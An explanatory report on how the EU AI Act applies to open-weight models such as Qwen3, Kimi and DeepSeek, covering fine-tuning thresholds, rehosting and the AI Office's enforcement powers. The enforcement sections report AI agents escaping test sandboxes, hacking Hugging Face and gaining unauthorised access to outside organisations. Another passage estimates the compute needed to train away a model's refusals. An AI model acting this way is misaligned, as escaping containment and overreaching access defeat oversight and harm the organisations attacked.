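- A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and a system that generates content must mark it as AI-generated.
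- A high-risk system needs risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight. Its provider must also complete a conformity assessment, affix the CE marking and register the system in an EU database.
- Most other products have no specific duties, though the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation always apply.

When preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that about 85 per cent of AI systems would fall into the last group. That estimate predates ChatGPT, and the share is probably lower now that so many products include a chatbot.

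Siemens is the best-known European company considering this use. Technology Magazine's *Siemens and Alibaba set to Bring Industrial AI to Scale* reports that Siemens will explore how Qwen models could improve its product lifecycle software, for instance by speeding up searches through a product's requirements. Huxiu, however, described Siemens as already building Qwen into the software. A search tool for engineers is unlikely to be high-risk, so Siemens would probably have few obligations beyond telling users when they are talking to an AI.

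### Fine-tuning it

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, they become the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Guidelines replace it with one of two fixed limits:

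- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

An ordinary fine-tuning run is nowhere near these limits. Suppose the Stuttgart company has 50,000 service reports and manuals, averaging 2,000 tokens each, and trains Qwen3 on all of them three times. That makes 300 million tokens. Using the same approximation as for the 10^25 threshold, with Qwen3's 22 billion active parameters, the run takes

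6 × 22 billion × 300 million ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

That would take about 22 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip at the speed the Commission assumes in its example, though a model this size needs several chips to hold it. The table compares the run with the limits and includes a second run using the same data on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 104 billion active parameters.

| Case | Limit | Fine-tuning run | Limit divided by run |
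|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, using its estimated compute | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^19 | About 40,000 |
| Qwen3-235B, if nobody could estimate its compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^19 | About 840 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, if it has systemic risk and its compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^20 | About 18,000 |

The choice of limit matters for much larger projects. A company that further trained Qwen3 on 500 billion tokens of European-language text would use 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is twice the lower fallback but only about 4 per cent of the limit based on Qwen3's size and training data. The company can use the higher limit because Alibaba disclosed how many tokens it trained on. Developers who keep that number secret make the higher limit harder to use for companies doing substantial work on their models, although an estimate from the model's size and a plausible range of training data may be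 enough.

The fallbacks also differ by a factor of a hundred, and a modifier must know whether the original model has systemic risk to choose between them. That is hard to find out without a public list of such models.

Reuters reported that Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open-source AI to train the company's own models for industrial automation, citing its low cost and ease of customisation. If Siemens does this by fine-tuning Qwen, the one-third test applies, and Alibaba will almost certainly remain the provider. If Siemens instead trains a new model from scratch on Qwen's output, the test does not apply because Siemens is the new model's developer. Siemens would then have a provider's duties if it placed the model on the market and the model was general-purpose, which a narrow model for factory controls might not be.

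### What a modifier owes above the limit

Under the European Commission's rules, a company that passes the limit has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data used for that modification. To reach the limit with Qwen3, the Stuttgart company would have to train it on about 12 trillion tokens. If it then published the result under a free licence, it could presumably claim the open-source exemption and would have to provide only the policy and summary for the new data.

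The consequences are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the fallback limit corresponds to more than 5 trillion tokens of further training, which few European companies could afford.

### Rehosting it

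A company that sells access to Qwen3 on its own servers has no duties for the model under Chapter V, just as Mistral has none when it hosts Chinese models. If the company also offers a chatbot, it is the provider of that system and must meet the transparency rules.

The Berlin search engine Ecosia shows how responsibility can be divided among three companies. TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Ecosia is replacing Mistral with models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which it gets through the German platform Melious. When someone uses Kimi through Ecosia:

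- Moonshot is the provider of the model;
- Melious runs the model and has no duties for it under Chapter V;
- Ecosia is probably the provider of the AI system, and has to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, said that the change had roughly halved costs and improved quality. He had been disappointed with Mistral's models and overloaded servers. *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française* (Cadot, 2026) reports that the company also complained about sovereignty and French nuclear power. Leaving a French developer for Chinese models can still be consistent with a concern for sovereignty, because a German platform can keep running weights it has downloaded whatever the developer later decides.

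Another German platform, nuwacom (2026), made Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM available to its customers in August and advertised them as a cheaper, "EU-sovereign" alternative to Microsoft's Copilot. These examples do not show that Chinese models are common in European business. *Trotz Spitzenleistung* (2026), a German article, reports that German users still rely mainly on American suppliers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and its headline says that Chinese models play no role for the country's companies. However, rehosting could hide some use, because customers may not know which model a platform runs.

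### When the developer has excluded the EU

Some developers try to keep their models out of Europe. Tencent's (2025) licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image model released that September, does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and neither does its licence for HunyuanVideo. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry also lists a Tencent community licence for the text model Hunyuan-7B, and a company should check whether that licence excludes Europe too.

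Suppose the Stuttgart company ignores the exclusion and builds HunyuanImage into a design program it sells in Germany. If the exclusion is clear enough, the Guidelines treat the company, not Tencent, as the model's provider. Tencent's wording is clear about the territory, though a regulator could ask whether a licence clause is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the file.

The company would then have heavier duties than someone who had fine-tuned a model past the one-third limit. The Guidelines limit a modifier's duties to its own changes, but not this company's. The company would have to produce a training summary for data it had never seen and technical documentation for a training run it had not carried out. The open-source exemption would not apply, because a licence that excludes the whole EU is not free and open-source.

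The company could dispute that it is the provider. Article 3's definition requires a provider to have developed the model or commissioned it, and the company did neither. The Guidelines stretch that definition so that someone is responsible for every model that reaches Europeans, but the Court of Justice might not accept this. Even so, a company would be unwise to rely on this argument when it could build on a model with an unrestricted licence.

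### Meeting product duties without the developer's documents

A company's duties for its product stay the same even if the model's developer is exempt from supplying documentation, or simply hasn't produced it.

A firm in Lyon might sell software for ranking job applicants that it built on Alibaba's open Qwen3 model. From December 2027, the firm will have to manage the risk that the software treats some applicants unfairly. It can test the finished product with CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age, record the results and correct any problems it finds, but it can't learn from the weights which data Alibaba used or how the data was filtered. Alibaba's training summary, due by August 2027, should help a little, but it will list sources without explaining why the model ranks one CV above another.

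The firm has no right to demand more from Alibaba while Qwen3 is exempt. It could choose a model with better documentation, pay a supplier whose contract requires it to answer questions, or do more testing itself. The exemption therefore moves some of the cost of a free model to the businesses that use it, and large companies can manage the testing more easily than small ones. Stanciuc reports that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building a platform where sectors such as energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. The platform is due by the end of 2026 and should help with security testing, but it won't supply missing information about how a model was made.

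Fine-tuning widens the gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that training on new data can change a model's biases and risks, yet below the one-third limit neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify who must update the model's documentation. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. This is hardly workable for open weights, because Alibaba doesn't know that the firm in Lyon has fine-tuned its model, let alone on what data. The firm should therefore keep its own record of the changes, which it will need for a high-risk product anyway.

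### Does the one-third rule miss dangerous changes?

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* objects that downstream companies may find the threshold difficult to measure, and that changes needing little compute can significantly affect a model's risks. For example, training Qwen3 on 10 million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold.

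A company can also make quite large changes to a model without becoming a provider under the indicative test. If DeepSeek trained V4 with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, another company could add 1.5 × 10^24, taking the total past 10^25, and still have used only a sixth of the original compute.

The European Commission does not want every modification to create a new provider, and EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes. The Commission also reasons that a modification above the limit has probably used enough data to make a separate copyright policy and training summary worthwhile. It made the limit relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed limit would treat the two differently. The Commission accepts that few modifications exceed the limit today, calls the limit "primarily forward-looking" and may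 change it.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the Code requires developers to test whether fine-tuning can remove their safeguards. So before publishing the weights, the original developer has to consider dangerous modifications that take little compute. Since a criminal who removes a model's refusals will not submit documentation to the AI Office, placing this duty on the original developer answers the criticism fairly well.

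It doesn't work for models without systemic risk, because their developers have no duty to assess such dangers. It also doesn't deal with a legitimate company that openly distributes a version with the refusals removed. The Commission could still argue that this version meets the underlying test of a significant change, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But its General FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company that relied on this could reasonably complain if the Commission then applied a different test. A second trigger for modifications that deliberately remove safeguards would cover this case without affecting the Stuttgart company and its service manuals.

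## What can the AI Office do to a provider that does not comply?

The AI Office can demand documents, test a model, require its provider to fix problems or take the model off the market, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work well against a company with customers or money in Europe but poorly against a lab that only posts weights from abroad. The Office also cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

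The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. News reports have since named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have said whether Mistral or any Chinese lab received one.

### From dialogue to recall

Most cases should start informally. The AI Office sees "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In these dialogues, its staff discuss a company's practices and how to improve them. The Office may use its formal powers when a dialogue is not enough.

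The AI Office's mildest formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for the reply's contents.

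It is less clear what happens if a provider doesn't answer a request. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says a refusal is "finable on its own". The Act's text supports this view, because it lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine and does not mention a second request. The second request therefore seems to be a step the Commission chose to add and could drop.

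If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to get access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't watch what the evaluators do. For an open model, the Office needs this power only for things the provider has not released, such as training records or the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that kept its hacking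 skill.

The strongest powers are in Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing training summary;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The only stated condition for requesting a withdrawal or recall is that it be "necessary and appropriate". In theory, the Commission could request a withdrawal over missing paperwork, though it would struggle to defend this in court. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of recalls only for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

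The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The implementing regulation allows this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This could be the most useful power over open models, because the Commission can use it before the weights are public. Mistral left 23 days between opening the Large 4 preview and publishing the weights, and Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days for K3.1 Pro. A provider might challenge such an order because Articles 92 and 101, which authorise the Commission to set procedures, do not mention interim measures.

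### How large can a fine be?

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to properly answer a request for information, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The table works out the maximum for two imaginary companies.

| | Small lab | Large group |
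|---|---|---|
| Worldwide annual turnover | €40 million | €100 billion |
| 3 per cent of turnover | €1.2 million | €3 billion |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine | €15 million | €3 billion |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 37.5 per cent | 3 per cent |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, and Article 101 has no lower cap for small companies. A start-up with almost no revenue could in principle be fined €15 million. But the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code.

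Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention parent companies. If a subsidiary develops a group's models, the group could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. For a group the size of Alibaba, accepting that argument could greatly reduce the maximum fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose the fine, counted from the day the infringement ends. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. A lab that has still not published a training summary is presumably committing a continuing infringement, so its five years have not begun. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

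### What has the AI Office done since August?

The requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the questions to Euractiv two days later. On safety, the Commission wanted to know:

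- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the advice they receive;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

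She did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately, which doesn't show whether they had been contacted. In September, Regnier said that the requests had gone mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, according to Cornelißen.

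In October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received demands for information after cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Bot Mutiny, relaying a Euronews report in *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), wrote that an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. By late November, it had asked both for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

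There are indirect reasons to suspect that some Chinese labs received the copyright questions. The Commission's public list shows only 21 signatories of the Copyright chapter. If that list is complete, at least ten of the 30-odd recipients had not signed the chapter, and the best-known non-signatories are Meta, Nvidia and the seven Chinese labs. Mistral also partly fits Virkkunen's description, since outside reviewers could not find information about Large 3's training data. But all this is inference, and the recipients could just as well include smaller, little-known companies.

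By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have fined any provider or ordered one to withdraw a model under these rules. Its first big cases may depend on whether the Act covers incidents that occur while a model is being tested before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts such testing, which made it unclear whether the rules covered the Hugging Face hack. This will matter for open models too, because Kimi K3 also escaped a test sandbox. The Commission can argue that, under its Guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of pre-training, but the Guidelines cannot override an exemption in the Act.

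### Who can report a provider?

The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority. It has also opened three channels for outsiders: a general complaints tool, a form for downstream providers and an anonymous tool for whistleblowers (PPC Land, *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

Only downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal channel for complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers missing documentation, copyright policies and safety duties. Under Article 89 (ai-act-law.eu), a complaint must identify the model provider's contact point, the facts, the rules in question and the reasons for believing the provider broke them. If a complaint leads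 to proceedings, the company that made it can comment before the Commission closes them.

A software firm in Lyon that builds on DeepSeek V4 could complain that DeepSeek had published no training summary. A novelist who thinks that DeepSeek trained on her books could not use the same form. She also could not use the European Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool*, because it excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. She therefore has no official way to report that the summary is missing, even though it is meant to help people like her. She can still write to the Office informally or sue under copyright law.

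The whistleblower tool is for people who work with AI providers. It could be valuable for open models, since employees know things that nobody can learn from the weights, such as the true training compute. But an engineer in Beijing would take a much greater risk in using it than one in Paris, because EU law can't protect her from her employer or her government.

Chinese developers almost certainly know about these powers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in August in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains them, including the power to have models taken down.

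### What if the lab has no office in Europe?

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk. The lab sells access in Asia but not in Europe, and it has no European staff, bank account or representative.

| Power | What the Commission can achieve | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Record a refusal, which is a separate ground for a fine | Make the lab answer |
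| Evaluation | Test the public weights without the lab's help | See training records or unreleased versions |
| Withdrawal or recall | Put the lab under a legal duty to stop supplying the model in the EU | Force a repository page offline in China |
| Fine | Collect from anything the lab owns in the EU, now or later | Collect in China without help from Chinese authorities |

If the lab did appoint a representative, the Office would have someone to write to. But Article 101 applies only to providers, so the Office couldn't fine the representative in the lab's place.

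An uncollected fine still has some effect. The Commission has five years to enforce it once it is final, and any attempt to collect it restarts the period. A lab that owed €15 million would find it hard to open a subsidiary in Munich or sell to a large European company. A lab that never wanted to do either might suffer little more than bad publicity.

Most of the well-known Chinese labs have more to lose than this imaginary one. Moonshot and DeepSeek offer Europeans paid API access, and Alibaba works with Siemens. An order to stop serving European customers would cost these companies revenue even if they never paid a fine. The Commission has the most influence over a lab's hosted services, but it can't recall weights that have already been released.

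### Can anyone recall published weights?

A developer can recall a hosted model by switching it off. Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, as having the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. None of these works for a model file on thousands of private computers, because users could return one copy and keep another, and the developer cannot disable the copies.

The licence is a further obstacle to a recall. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which is expressly irrevocable, so it cannot withdraw the permission it has already given. If the Commission ordered a recall, Mistral could delete its own repository page, shut down hosted access and ask users to stop using the model, but users who ignored the request would not be breaking the licence.

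The order could still reduce use of the model. Banks and hospitals tend to avoid software that a regulator has withdrawn, and fewer new users would find the model if it disappeared from its main page. But criminals would keep their copies, and some legitimate users might switch to unofficial copies, which could be less safe because they no longer receive corrections.

Ordering a provider to withdraw a dangerous open model after release therefore does little to prevent the most serious misuse. The Commission would do better to act in the days or weeks between a hosted launch and the upload of the weights, or to settle its concerns in dialogue before the launch. Either option requires the lab to notify the Commission on time. Mistral would probably obey an interim order, but a Chinese lab determined to publish could upload the weights anyway.

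### Repositories, cloud hosts and app stores

Article 93 gives the Commission power over providers, and companies that only distribute someone else's model are not providers. The Commission can ask Hugging Face to remove a model, and Hugging Face may well agree, but Chapter V does not oblige it to. Likewise, an order against Moonshot would not require a German cloud company to stop running Moonshot's Kimi models for its customers.

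The Commission would have to look to other laws:

- **Repositories:** the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content and to decide on the reports. A regulator could argue that a model in breach of the AI Act is illegal content, but this is untested for weights. A missing training summary would be a weak basis for the argument.
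- **Cloud hosts:** the company may have duties for a finished AI system, such as a chatbot it offers under its own name. Authorities can act against that system even though they can't order the host to delete the model.
- **App stores:** an app such as DeepSeek's chatbot is an AI system, so authorities have wider powers. EU product law lets them have online offers removed when a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works.

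In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China. Her complaint did not cover the model's weights, which anyone could still download and run without sending DeepSeek any data.

The EU could extend Article 93 to repositories, which would make withdrawal orders more effective against the main public copy. But it would also make sites like Hugging Face enforce rules about training runs they know nothing about. A narrow power to order the removal of one named model, after an evaluation has found a serious systemic risk, would avoid most of that problem. Neither option would reach copies on file-sharing networks.

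### Does the Office have enough staff?

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Uuk reports that in late September The New York Times gave a figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit. The difference may reflect new staff or a different way of counting.

The chairs of the Code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. If there were 15, 36 people would work out to two or three per company to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The workload will grow if the number of models above 10^25 FLOP passes 100 by 2028, as forecasters expect.

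In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. After the Hugging Face hack, Brando Benifei, who leads Parliament's work on AI, objected that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Axel Voss, a German conservative who usually supports the Commission president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

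The EU sought access to Anthropic's closed model Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. It can get open-weight models without that delay, but it can't tell from the weights how much compute the training took. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' figures on compute and test results. This would be especially useful for models like DeepSeek V4 that are close to the threshold.

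### Do signatories carry costs that Chinese labs avoid?

If Mistral follows the Code and a Chinese competitor ignores the Act, Mistral pays for work that its competitor skips. The Commission responds that the same duties bind every provider on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the Code. This is legally correct, and a Chinese lab that needs a representative and hasn't signed the Code has to do more than Mistral to comply.

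The Act gives a European company a stronger reason to comply than a Chinese one, because the Commission is more likely to collect a fine from it. Suppose two small labs, one based in France like Mistral and the other in China, commit the same infringement, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a €15 million fine. The French lab would have to pay because of where it is based, so its expected cost is €1.5 million. If the Commission had only a one-in-five chance of collecting from the Chinese lab, that lab's expected cost would be €300,000. These probabilities are invented, but the direction of the difference is realistic.

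For most open models, though, compliance costs little, because the exemption leaves only the copyright policy and the training summary as requirements. Given the doubts about Large 3's summary, it isn't clear that Mistral has so far spent more on these than its competitors.

The complaint is stronger for models with systemic risk, which probably include Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that skipped the safety work could release its model earlier and with fewer staff. There are no public figures for what the work costs Mistral, and no evidence that Moonshot has refused to do it.

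Compliance costs also seem too small to explain why European customers choose Chinese models. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent after moving to DeepSeek-V3, and that Lindy saved about 95 per cent on running costs when it replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4. Preparing documents and testing a model are largely fixed costs that don't rise with use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told The Next Web that Europe still lacks "the capital to finance our own alternatives".

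Early enforcement is also evidence against the complaint. Companies already talking to the Office could often avoid a formal request in August, while those it had not heard from were more likely to get one. The open letter's signatories argue that full enforcement would benefit European companies, and this seems right for Mistral, provided the Office pursues foreign labs as persistently as European ones.

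The AI Office could most easily show that it enforces the rules consistently by acting on missing summaries of training content. It can check whether a summary exists without access to the model or an estimate of its compute, and it can apply the same test to Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4.
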